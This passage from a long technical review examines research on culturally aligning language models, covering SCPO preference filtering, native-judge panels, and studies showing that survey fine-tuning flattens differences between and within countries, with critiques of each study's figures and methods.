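1. *Filtering* keeps a pair only if p is below a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, only pairs on which the general model disagrees with the person remain. The others presumably reflect tastes that people share everywhere.
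2. *Weighting* multiplies each remaining pair's training loss by W = min(e^((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1), where β is about 1. The more strongly the general model disagrees, the less the pair counts.

For example, a Canadian preferred an answer that declined to judge whether Nietzsche was wrong over one that described the debate about him. The general model scored the preferred answer −0.89 and the other 0.51. This gives p = 0.20, so the pair stays with a weight of 0.25. On a question about mowing a lawn, the general model's preference almost completely matched an Israeli participant's, so filtering removes the pair. Together, the steps make the new model learn mainly from mild disagreements, on the assumption that strong disagreements are more often errors or extreme views.

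That assumption can fail. Another Canadian asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese, and rejected an answer that began as if the model were 58 and had always wanted to learn a language. The general reward model scored that answer much higher than the one the person chose (4.75 against −1.5), so the person's sensible choice gets a weight of only 0.002. The disagreement has no obvious connection to Canada. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that preferences that differ from the general model's scores do not necessarily reflect authentic cultural values.

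The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each version picked the answer the person preferred, averaged over the seven countries. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAssistant is a small, older reward model, and Tülu 3 is a newer one with 8 billion parameters.

| Version | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, pairs where the general model disagreed | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6 | 0 by definition | 62.6 |
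| Trained on all the country's pairs | 62.1 | 27.4 | 62.9 |
| Filtering only | 46.9 | 63.0 | 39.1 |
| Weighting only | 61.1 | 18.2 | 63.0 |
| Both | 62.7 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| Both, with adjusted settings | 63.4 | 28.7 | 61.8 |

Filtering alone did worse than guessing, probably because nearly every example taught the model to reverse its earlier judgment. Combining the two steps avoided this. With the adjusted settings, the method used 58% of the pairs and still beat ordinary training by 1.3 points for OpenAssistant. Training on a random selection of the same size reached about 60%, so it matters which pairs remain.

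However, the gain is modest. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, so Oh and colleagues may have used the test data to choose the best settings. With Tülu 3, the combined method did worse than no training, and weighting alone added only half a point.

Results also varied widely by country, which the averages don't show. For Mexico, OpenAssistant's accuracy was 60.9% with ordinary training and 67.7% with the combined method. For South Africa, ordinary training lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 61.8%, and SCPO with adjusted settings roughly restored it. In a further test on survey questions, similarity to national answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7. But that figure covers only four countries, selected because SCPO had done well there, and Australia's score fell slightly.

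SCPO can therefore help some countries with little data, but a developer has to check each country. All the data were in English, even for Chile, Mexico and Israel. The tests covered the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with them.

### Predicting results from the text

Fine-tuning a model to test a dataset is expensive. In *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether measurable features of the text could predict cultural performance before fine-tuning. They sampled 1,000 examples from each of 9 Arabic, 10 Japanese and 13 Chinese datasets, which included exam questions, news and social media posts. They then used ten measures to describe how varied the vocabulary was, how often phrases recurred and how similar the examples were in meaning.

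Many of these measures rise and fall together, so the researchers condensed them separately for each language with principal component analysis, which replaces related measures with a few combined scores. The first score mostly reflected similarity in meaning and was high for knowledge-dense question-and-answer datasets. The second reflected surface variety. The third mostly reflected richness of vocabulary for Arabic but similarity in meaning for Chinese.

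Masoud and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the datasets and compared the three scores with results on cultural tests. Many correlations were high, but they varied between models. In Arabic, the first score correlated at 0.85 with Llama's results on one knowledge test, and the second score correlated at 0.82 with Mistral's results on another. With only nine datasets, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They calculated a great many correlations, so some would exceed that threshold by chance.

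A second experiment, in Arabic only, tested the scores more directly. From each of several datasets, the researchers selected about 2,000 examples that were high on a score, 2,000 that were low and 2,000 at random. The table compares training on the high and low selections with training on the random one.

| Model | Density of meaning (high / low) | Surface variety (high / low) | Vocabulary and style (high / low) |
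|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | slightly better / worse | worse / worse | better / about the same |
| Mistral | worse / better | worse / worse | better / worse |
| DeepSeek | worse / worse | worse / better | better / slightly better |

Selecting data with a rich vocabulary was the only method that helped all three models. Masoud and colleagues suggest that it adds variety while keeping the content close to the models' original training data, whereas the other methods cause larger shifts that some models handle better than others. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the three models also differ in size and training history.

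A developer with an Arabic dataset could reasonably prefer texts with a varied vocabulary. This advice doesn't apply to Chinese, where the third score measures something else. In either language, a small trial run with the actual model is safer than predicting the result from the text.

### Who counts as a native judge

Projects that rely on native judges define "native" very differently. *JuICE* (2026) accepts people who have spent at least half their lives in the country. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) requires ten years' residence and two parents who are also natives and live there, which excludes many children of immigrants and of mixed families. In CARE, living abroad was one of the qualifications for writing new questions. Students abroad may notice customs that people at home take for granted, but they are likely to be younger and better educated than most people in their home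 country. Asking people at home to rate a sample of the answers again would show whether this matters.

Strict rules don't make a panel representative either. Of JuICE's 14 judges from Bangladesh, 13 were men, and nobody on its panels from Bangladesh, Indonesia or South Korea was over 44. CARE had two main annotators for the entire Arab world. If 10% of a population hold a minority view, there is an 81% chance that neither of two randomly chosen judges holds it. *GENDIS* (2026) had three people from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria label comments about gender, and notes that such small panels can't show which disagreements reflect people's backgrounds.

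Even with larger panels, researchers would still have to decide how to combine the judgments. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which examines slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that simply aggregating labels misses the range of views within a minority group. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises benchmarks more generally for using the majority's judgment as the correct answer and treating disagreement as noise.

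CARE's judges agreed remarkably well. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was between 0.84 and 0.92. Other projects report much less agreement:

- In *NepPlural* (2026), any two of three Nepali speakers gave the same label to only 65% to 69% of comments about migration.
- In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of African communities often agreed on the kind of cultural marker in a story, but less on which words expressed it.
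- Sahu and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha of only 0.24 to 0.57 on whether and how a text was cultural.
- *Whose Norms?* (2026) found the least agreement when people judged scenarios from their own country.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. CARE's judges compared answers from models of very different quality, and many of the questions had a factual answer. Judges can easily agree that one explanation of a proverb is right and another is nonsense. It is harder for them to agree on whether a guest behaved rudely, so CARE's high agreement doesn't show that two judges would be enough for such questions.

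CARE paid judges $18 an hour. If each rating took a minute, one judgment on each of the 31,700 answers would cost about $9,500, and ten on each would cost about $95,000. Choosing judges by their personal values, which predict ratings better than demographic groups do, is also costly and hard to scale, according to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026). A project with a limited budget could use two judges for questions of fact and save larger panels for questions on which the first few judges disagree.

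## How fine-tuning erases differences between cultures

For *Aligned but Flattened*, published in September 2026, researchers fine-tuned six models on survey answers from 14 countries, then tested whether the models still answered differently for people from different places. All six models' answers moved closer to people's on average, but the models almost stopped distinguishing between countries.

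### The diversity score

The researchers measure *diversity* as the average dissimilarity between a model's answers for personas from different cultures. If the model answers yᵢ for one persona and yⱼ for another, then

D = 100 × average of (1 − S(yᵢ, yⱼ))

Diversity is the average of 1 − S over all questions and pairs of personas from different countries, where S is the similarity of the two personas' answers. When the options have an order, S is soft accuracy, which gives partial credit for answers that are close. When they have no order, S is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If a Nigerian persona answers 1 and a Chinese persona answers 3 on a four-point scale, their dissimilarity is two thirds. A model that gives every persona the same answer has a diversity of 0.

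Alignment also uses S, but compares each persona's answer with that of the real respondent it is based on. People have an alignment of 100 by definition, and their diversity is 37.9. Higher diversity is not always better, since a model could raise it by answering at random.

### Six models before and after training

The models had 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each played 80 respondents from each of the 14 countries and answered 31 WVS questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and elections. The personas gave the respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The training data were 20 other people's answers per country to the same questions, and the researchers made sure that these answers varied. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with one pass through about 24,000 examples. They also trained a second version of each model on the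 same data without the United States and Australia.

Each cell in the table lists the results for the untuned model, the model tuned on all 14 countries and the model tuned on 12, in that order. The last column is the share of answers that match the most common human answer.

| Model | Diversity | Options used per question | Majority answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 / 5.7 / 0.5 | 2.48 / 1.07 / 1.09 | 40.9 / 47.6 / 47.5 |
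| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 / 10.0 / 10.6 | 2.06 / 1.51 / 1.41 | 40.8 / 57.7 / 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 / 3.9 / 5.2 | 2.31 / 1.65 / 1.71 | 41.6 / 56.5 / 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 / 5.1 / 3.4 | 2.66 / 1.06 / 1.23 | 40.6 / 55.6 / 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 / 10.0 / 7.2 | 2.39 / 1.42 / 1.45 | 38.5 / 52.3 / 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 / 5.7 / 5.0 | 2.64 / 1.19 / 1.31 | 40.2 / 54.8 / 51.5 |
| People | 37.9 | 3.61 | 50.0 |

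Alignment rose in every model, with gains ranging from 1.7 points (Gemma) to 11.9 points (Mistral). The average difference between two people from different countries, the human diversity figure, is 37.9, so a model that copied the answer of a random person from another country would have an alignment of about 62. Mistral reached 69.9 and Llama-3 reached 68.0 after tuning on 12 countries.

The researchers infer from the low diversity scores that tuned models would give identical answers for different cultures more than 90% of the time, which is a little too strong. On a four-point scale, two neighbouring answers count as only a third of a full difference, so with a diversity score of 10, up to 30% of pairs could still differ. But diversity fell greatly in every model, and it fell on questions for which the training data contained a variety of answers.

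### How much of the loss is between countries

The human figure of 37.9 reflects differences between individuals as well as differences between countries. In the earlier example, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people choose options 1 to 4. If two countries both had these shares, a random person from one would still differ from a random person from the other by 36 on average on this scale. A model could therefore score well below 37.9 without losing any difference between countries.

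*Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a related study by an overlapping team, helps to separate differences between countries from disagreement within them. It compared only the majority answers of Brazil, China, Mexico, New Zealand and Nigeria. On 223 WVS questions, these answers were 44.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 100. The formula squares the differences, which gives large ones more weight, but even without squaring, the average distance must be at least 19 (with longer answer scales counting for more). The comparison is rough because the two studies used different countries and questions, but it suggests that models with a diversity below 11 have lost real differences between countries.

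The same study found flattening in models without cultural fine-tuning, including large ones. None of the 18 untuned models reached the human diversity score of 44.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 25.1. Random sampling alone could produce scores of 7 to 15, so some of the models' diversity is unrelated to culture. Using a different model for each country hardly helped. The most diverse of 1.89 million possible combinations scored only 1.65 points more than the best single model.

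Some of the diversity that fine-tuning removed was probably worth losing. Among the six untuned models in *Aligned but Flattened*, those with more diverse answers tended to have lower alignment (a correlation of −0.91), which suggests that part of their diversity was error. The prompt may have contributed by encouraging models to exaggerate, since it told them that others would read their choice and that their goal was to convince those readers it came from the persona. But the correlation comes from only six models, and *Beyond Alignment* found almost no correlation among its 18 models (−0.12).

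### The majority answer and the middle answer

The researchers describe two patterns in the tuned models' answers. In one, the models converge on the most common human answer. When people were asked how often they attend religious services, their answers were spread over seven options, and 39% chose the most common one. The tuned models mostly chose that option, whatever persona they were given.

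The table supports only part of this account. The tuned models often used little more than one option per question, but they matched the most common human answer only about half the time, so they often converged on an answer other than the majority's. On the question about religious services, for example, Qwen3 tuned on 12 countries mostly chose an option that only 6% of people had picked.

The second pattern is that the tuned models choose a middle option on questions with ordered answers. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every persona. According to the paper, 53.8% of people said "trust somewhat", 26.9% "do not trust very much" and 15.4% "do not trust at all". The researchers interpret the models' choice as strategic, because it is next to the options that most other people chose.

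Their own figures are evidence against this. With those shares, always answering "trust somewhat" would give a soft accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for "do not trust very much", so a model that stayed close to as many people as possible would answer "trust somewhat". The models also never trained on soft accuracy, since supervised fine-tuning rewards only the exact answer in each example, not a neighbouring one.

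The human shares are also doubtful. The next table gives the answers from seven of the 14 countries, taken from the IHSN survey catalogue, as percentages of all respondents. Some rows add up to less than 100 because not everybody answered.

| Country | Completely | Somewhat | Not very much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 7.2 | 72.1 | 15.6 | 3.0 |
| New Zealand | 6.9 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 3.2 |
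| Jordan | 4.1 | 42.0 | 29.7 | 21.5 |
| Uruguay | 11.9 | 32.7 | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| China | 0.5 | 16.4 | 57.2 | 24.6 |
| Tajikistan | 2.7 | 17.2 | 28.6 | 51.6 |
| Bolivia | 1.9 | 15.7 | 30.0 | 51.0 |

King's College London's *The state of social trust* (2023) gives figures for four more of the 14 countries. The share of people who trust foreigners completely or somewhat was 30% in Morocco, 32% in Nigeria, 37% in Russia and 74% in the United States. With these included, the average across 11 countries is about 44%. Even if everybody in the other three, Cyprus, Serbia and Tunisia, trusted foreigners, the average for all 14 would be about 56%, below the 58% implied by the paper's figures. The paper's figures may describe a small subgroup, since they exactly match 14, 7, 4 and 1 out of 26 people.

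If the seven countries in the table count equally, "do not trust very much" is the middle answer. Always giving it would earn a soft accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for "trust somewhat". So the models may indeed have learned to give the middle answer of the whole pool, but the score still can't be the reason, because it wasn't used in training. The training answers are a more likely explanation. The researchers selected them for variety, which may have made "do not trust very much" the most common answer to this question. Counting the training answers would show whether it was.

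The tuned models that answered "do not trust very much" every time erased a large difference between countries. The most common answer is "trust somewhat" in four of the seven countries, "do not trust very much" in China, and "do not trust at all" in Tajikistan and Bolivia. A model that gave each country's most common answer would have a diversity of 35 on this question, while these tuned models had a diversity of 0.

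### A badly represented group in Nigeria

A single answer per question does the most harm to people whose views are far from it. The researchers found that fine-tuning could make the models fit the Nigerian group with the lowest alignment even less well.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned on 14 countries | Tuned on 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.6 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.9 | 47.7 | 42.9 |
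| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 42.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.5 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.4 | 48.2 | 43.2 |

Qwen2.5's alignment with this group fell by more than a quarter, from 51.52 to 37.59, although the model's average alignment rose. The paper describes such damage as common to all the model families, but that is true only of the versions tuned on 12 countries. When tuned on all 14, three models improved, two got clearly worse and one barely changed.

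The paper also doesn't specify whether the researchers picked the group before or after training. If they picked it afterwards, they would tend to find a group whose results had worsened, even if results for most Nigerians had improved. Like the losses among Chinese personas in Czolgowski and Iyasele's experiment, the findings are a reason to be cautious about averages, but they don't show how Nigerians fared overall.

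### Leaving out two Western countries

The versions without the United States and Australia tested whether mainstream Western data cause the flattening. Removing these countries raised Nigeria's share of the training examples from 7.4% to 8.7%. If their data had been outweighing data from the other countries, diversity should have recovered and the Nigerian group should have gained.

Without the American and Australian answers, diversity was lower in four of the six models than with all 14 countries, falling almost to zero in Gemma, and only slightly higher in the two Llamas. Results for the Nigerian group were worse in five models. One possible reason is that Americans and Australians often give answers that are rare elsewhere, for example about trust in foreigners. The remaining answers are more alike, so the model may learn to rely less on the country in the prompt.

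The full training set had a similar number of examples for each country and still produced flattened models, so this kind of balance is not enough to prevent flattening. It may still help, but the researchers never trained on a badly unbalanced set for comparison. Their smaller set also kept New Zealand, which is culturally close to Australia, and had 15% fewer examples in total.

### The search for a cause inside the models

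The researchers suspect that the cause is how neural networks learn. Trained networks tend to settle on simple solutions, in which their internal activity varies along only a few independent directions. This is called the *low-rank simplicity bias*. On their account, the original training has already fixed most of a model's internal structure, so fine-tuning has little room left to work in. The most common answers take up that room, and less prominent cultural information is lost.

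To look for evidence, they examined the models' *neurons*, small units that each produce a number, called an activation, as the model processes text. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each question, they recorded the 100 neurons with the highest activations in every layer of the model.
2. They combined these neurons across all the questions into one set. A larger set means that different questions activate different neurons.
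3. They compared the set before fine-tuning with the set afterwards.

In most cases, less than 10% of the original set of neurons remained after fine-tuning. New neurons joined, but in most models they numbered less than half of the original set, and in Qwen2.5 only a quarter. A model that started with 1,000 of these neurons would keep fewer than 100 and gain fewer than 500, so it would rely on a smaller and mostly different set.

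This fits the hypothesis, but so do other explanations. A model may use fewer neurons because it has learned to give everybody the same answer, which would make the smaller set an effect of flattening rather than its cause. The change could also come from practice at replying with a single number. Training a model on multiple-choice mathematics questions would show whether the set shrinks without cultural content. The number of active neurons is also only a rough measure of the number of independent directions, since the same neurons can combine in many ways.

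The researchers call the analysis an "interpretive lens" and do not present it as causal proof. To prove causation, they would have to change the neurons' activity and see whether the differences between countries return. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that such interventions are possible. It shifted the values of three small models by altering their internal activity, without retraining. Changing one cultural dimension also moved another, which is compatible with the idea that cultural information shares a limited space.

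*The Wedge Questions*, by contrast, reports that the general training that makes models helpful and inoffensive also makes their answers more alike, but appeared to sharpen the distinctions between cultures inside the models. The paper's explanation is that a model has to recognise where cultures disagree in order to stay neutral. Fine-tuning on survey answers may work differently, but uniform answers alone don't prove that a model has lost its knowledge of how cultures differ.

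A simpler explanation starts from the training data, where a persona never fully determines a person's answer. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, points out that the best single guess for each persona must therefore vary less than people's actual answers do. In *Aligned but Flattened*, the models always gave their most probable answer, which would hide any variety left in the probabilities. This is unlikely to explain all of the lost spread, because Ziaei found that sampling answers at random from two other fine-tuned models restored hardly any of it.

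Ziaei's argument explains the loss of variety within a country better than the loss between countries. The best single guess about trust in foreigners differs between Bolivia and Australia, and every persona names the country, so a model that had learned these differences would still show them. Perhaps one pass through the data was enough to learn which answers are common overall, but not which are common in each country. Training for longer and measuring diversity throughout would test this.

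CultureSPA's results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't have to flatten cultural differences. Its training data contained only answers that changed when the prompt named a country, and the tuned model separated unrelated countries better than before. The data in *Aligned but Flattened* contained individuals' answers, which vary a great deal for reasons other than country. Because the two studies used different measures, they can't show whether this difference in data explains the results, but it would be worth testing directly.

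### What remains untested

The researchers trained six small models using only supervised fine-tuning. They did not test DPO or reinforcement learning because reliable cultural preferences and rewards are hard to obtain. They asked every question in English and accepted only a numbered option as an answer, so a tuned model might still express cultural differences in open conversation.

They did not test a remedy either, but they suggest *knowledge distillation*, in which one model is trained to imitate another, to preserve the original model's knowledge of smaller cultures. Imitation could also preserve mistakes, since the untuned models were already less diverse than people and some of their diversity was probably error. Another option would be to apply ACE-Align's target, the difference between two groups' answers, to pairs of countries. This would penalise a model for giving the same answer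 about trust for Bolivians and Australians, and also for exaggerating the difference between them.

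## How fine-tuning narrows opinion within a country

A model can give different answers for Bolivia and Australia but the same answer for every Bolivian. The diversity score in *Aligned but Flattened* mixes differences between countries with differences between individuals, so it can't show how much disagreement remains within one country. Ziaei measured this directly and found that the most accurate of 16 models kept about half of the human spread of opinion on average, but only 11% of it in Nigeria. Fine-tuning does not have to narrow opinion. The effect depends largely on what the model is trained to do and how researchers draw answers from it, and training on all the answers people gave preserves far more of the spread.

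### The spread ratio

The *spread ratio* is the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by that of people's answers. Ziaei calculated it for each question in each country and then took the average. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, a ratio above 1 means they vary more, and a ratio of 0 means the model gives everybody the same answer.

In the earlier example, where 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people choose options 1 to 4, the standard deviation of people's answers is 1. A model that always answers 3 has a ratio of 0. A model that answers 1 half the time and 3 the other half has a perfect ratio of 1, but its normalised Wasserstein distance from people is 0.33, the same as for a model that always answers 4. The ratio is therefore only meaningful alongside other scores. Ziaei also reports accuracy (how often the model gives a respondent's exact answer) and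 the Wasserstein distance.

### Following one model family

Ziaei used 21 WVS questions and 12 countries, with 15 questions for training and six for testing. The test questions cover the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. Each persona describes a real respondent in about 60 words, including their religion, their trust in others and their position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Two of the test questions help determine those positions, but leaving them out did not change the overall pattern.

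Eleven models were tested without survey training, and five were tested after training on up to 100,000 respondent-question pairs. The test had 10,000 such pairs, and the main experiment used each model's most likely answer.

The clearest results come from Llama 3.1 70B and the Tulu 3 models, which the research institute AI2 built from it in several stages of *post-training* (all training after the initial training on text), releasing a model after each stage. Ziaei then tuned one of these models further, using DPO on pairs of survey answers in which the respondent's own answer was preferred over a different answer from someone else.

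| Stage | Accuracy, % | Spread ratio, all countries | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 50.3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning (SFT) | 51.2 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO on general preferences | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, tuned with DPO on survey answers | 57.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

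Most of the spread in the model's answers disappeared during instruction tuning, when the model learned to follow requests. Some of that spread was probably noise, since the original model's answers varied more than respondents' answers and were further from them on average. The original model also needed a different prompt because it had no chat format, and this difference may explain part of the drop.

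Survey tuning then raised accuracy by 8.2 points and lowered the ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. It still brought the model's answers closer to people's overall, because the average answer was now nearer to theirs. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers fell from 0.69 to 0.55 steps on the answer scale.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model narrows opinion within a country. A lookup table with the most common answer to each question in each country would be right 63.2% of the time (calculated on the test answers themselves). It would be more accurate than all 16 models, but its spread ratio would be 0.

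### The gap between WEIRD and other countries

The next table gives the survey-tuned Tulu model's results by country. For the last column, Ziaei estimated the spread ratio of an ideal predictor that gives each persona the average answer of the people who match that persona.

| Country | Accuracy, % | Spread ratio | Ideal predictor of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
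| Australia | 57.5 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Germany | 56.9 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Netherlands | 58.9 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| China | 53.9 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Brazil | 51.1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Bangladesh | 62.9 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Indonesia | 68.2 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 51.7 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The British figure is too high because interviewers in Great Britain did not ask about wife-beating, a question on which the model's ratio was 0 in all 11 other countries. If Britain's sixth result were also 0, its average would be about 0.73, in line with the other WEIRD countries. The gap between the two groups of countries is large either way, but it can't be seen in the accuracy scores, since the model was right more often in Nigeria than in Britain.

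The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are below the ideal predictor's, and Ziaei concludes that the model's answers vary less than the personas justify. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model gave its most likely answer rather than an average. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 90% of one group and 70% of the other answer yes to a question. The most likely answer is yes in both groups, so a model that estimated both percentages correctly would still have a ratio of 0.

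The high ratios for WEIRD countries need the same caution. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other answer yes, the most likely answer is yes for the first group and no for the second. A model that gives each group's most likely answer has a perfect spread ratio of 1, but it turns a ten-percentage-point difference into total disagreement. Australia's 0.79, more than twice the ideal predictor's ratio, could partly come from such exaggeration.

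Ziaei suggests that non-WEIRD countries lose more because less of the original training text is about them, but does not measure this. Every post-trained model outside the Qwen family had a gap of 0.20 to 0.43 between the two groups of countries. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the gap was at most 0.08 before survey tuning and after DPO or GRPO, and both groups scored 0.68 after SFT. Post-training therefore doesn't always create the gap. But the untuned Qwen was right only 38.4% of the time, less than the 52.6% it would have scored by always giving each question's most common answer, so much of its spread was error.

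### Attempts to restore the spread

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its answers. At 0 it always gives the most likely answer, and at 1 it draws answers according to its own probabilities. If a tuned model still spread its probability across different answers, raising the temperature would make its answers more varied. Going from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the survey-tuned Tulu model's answers and moved its ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen tuned with DPO, it changed 7.1% of the answers and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the Wasserstein distance did not improve. Ziaei did not try temperatures above 1.

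In the second attempt, Ziaei sent a random 5% of the questions to the untuned Qwen and the rest to the tuned Tulu model. On test data Ziaei had not used to choose the 5% share, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, accuracy fell by 1.3 points and the Wasserstein distance improved slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

Even this partial recovery may not reflect Nigerian opinions, because a few stray answers are enough to bring the ratio close to 1. On the ten-point wife-beating question, Nigerians' answers have a mean of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 1.99. A model that answers 1 in 95% of cases and 10 in the other 5% has a standard deviation of 1.96, so its ratio is nearly perfect, but its mean is only 1.45 and hardly any of its answers are realistic.

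Prompting had a larger effect. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o to answer as one randomly drawn person who fits the profile, its ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.68. When Ziaei had it state a probability for each option and sampled answers from those probabilities, the ratio overshot to 1.34 and accuracy fell by 12 points, but the Wasserstein distance improved from 0.63 to 0.57. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a faithful simulation, because always giving the most common answer is right more often than answering in the same proportions as people. Ziaei did not try these prompts on the survey-tuned models.

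Finally, Ziaei trained Qwen with GRPO, using two rewards. The first gave 1 point for a respondent's exact answer and a penalty for other answers that grew with their distance from it. Training with this reward changed almost nothing. The second, which the paper calls "distribution-shaped", was the share of people in the country who gave the model's answer, divided by the share who gave the most common one. In the four-option example, the rewards for options 1 to 4 are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Always answering 4 therefore earns 1, while answering in the same proportions as people earns only 0.75 on average. As one would expect from such a reward, training raised accuracy to 47.5% and reduced the spread ratio to 0.21.

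Ziaei acknowledges that always giving the most common answer maximises this reward. The experiment therefore doesn't test rewards that compare whole distributions. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward. Like the GRPO reward in the ACE-Align comparison, it favours answers that the model gives less often than people do. During training, a program keeps a running estimate of how often the model gives each answer for each demographic group, such as Republicans. For options without an order, the reward for an answer is the share of people in the group who choose it minus the share of the time the model does. If 40% of a group choose an option and the model chooses it 80% of the time, the reward for choosing it is −0.40. If 20% choose an option that the model never chooses, the reward is +0.20. For ordered options,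 the reward uses cumulative shares.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on American survey data, giving equal weight to the distribution reward and a reward for accuracy. They compared it with the same model trained without the distribution reward. Adding that reward lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are (0 means identical), from 0.104 to 0.068 on familiar questions and from 0.103 to 0.088 on new ones. Accuracy stayed about the same. Rewards on distributions can therefore counteract some of the narrowing, at least in one small model and one country. The accuracy reward probably limited the effect, since it favours the most common answer.

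### What the training aims at

According to Ziaei, cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning, leads a model to give the average answer for each persona, and these averages vary less than people do. That is true of training that minimises squared errors. Cross-entropy has a different optimum. If a share pₖ of the people with a persona choose option k, and the model gives that option a probability of qₖ, the average loss is

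L = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

The loss is lowest when qₖ equals pₖ for every option, so the model should learn the whole distribution of answers. In the four-option example, a model whose probabilities exactly match people's shares has a loss of 1.28. One that gives option 4 a probability of 97% and the others 1% each has a loss of 2.78. Researchers lose the spread of answers afterwards, when they take only the most likely one.

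That would not explain why a temperature of 1 failed to bring the spread back. But both models in the temperature test had been through DPO, which has yet another optimum. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that if a share p of people prefer one of two answers, the ideal DPO model gives that answer a probability proportional to

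π₀ × p^(1/β)

Here π₀ is its probability in the starting model, and β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to that starting model. Ziaei used a β of 0.05, which raises the share of people giving each answer to the 20th power. If 60% of the people with a persona give one answer and 40% the other, and the starting model has no preference, the tuned model gives the first answer with a probability of 99.97%. Even when answers are drawn at random from these probabilities, the result is almost always the first answer.

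The formula describes completed training on two options, but Ziaei's models made only one pass through the data, so the real effect is probably weaker. In this example, a temperature of 20 would restore the 60–40 split. Slocum and colleagues note that higher temperatures work for multiple-choice answers but quickly garble longer texts.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) followed a model through DPO on conflicting preferences. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured the preferred answer for majority views but the rejected answer for minority views.

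Ziaei did tune one model, a Qwen, with cross-entropy. Its ratio fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68, but Ziaei recorded only its most likely answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models on individual respondents' answers and read the probabilities directly instead. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. In the four-option example, this chance is 30% for people and 100% for a model that always answers 4. The table shows the model's chance divided by people's for the WVS. A value of 1 is ideal, and higher values mean the model's answers vary too little. The figures are medians over about 8,000 combinations of a question and a demographic group in 22 countries.

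| Model | Before tuning | After tuning on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.04 | 1.02 |

Results on two American surveys were similar. About 3,000 examples were enough to bring all the medians within 10% of the ideal, but very small training sets could worsen the results. Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1 and rose to as much as 1.39 on the WVS before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that a model's chance of matching answers can't differ from people's by more than the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. At a divergence of 0.01, the difference is at most 10 percentage points.

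This is strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't inherently narrow opinion. It also changes how to read *Aligned but Flattened*, whose models were trained on individual answers in a similar way but always gave the answer they rated most likely. Their probabilities may still have reflected some of the disagreement within countries, and Ziaei's temperature test can't rule this out because it covered only DPO models. However, Skobelev and colleagues tested their models on other respondents but not on new questions, so their result doesn't show that the models would produce the right amount of variety on subjects outside the training data.

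### Training on the full distribution of answers

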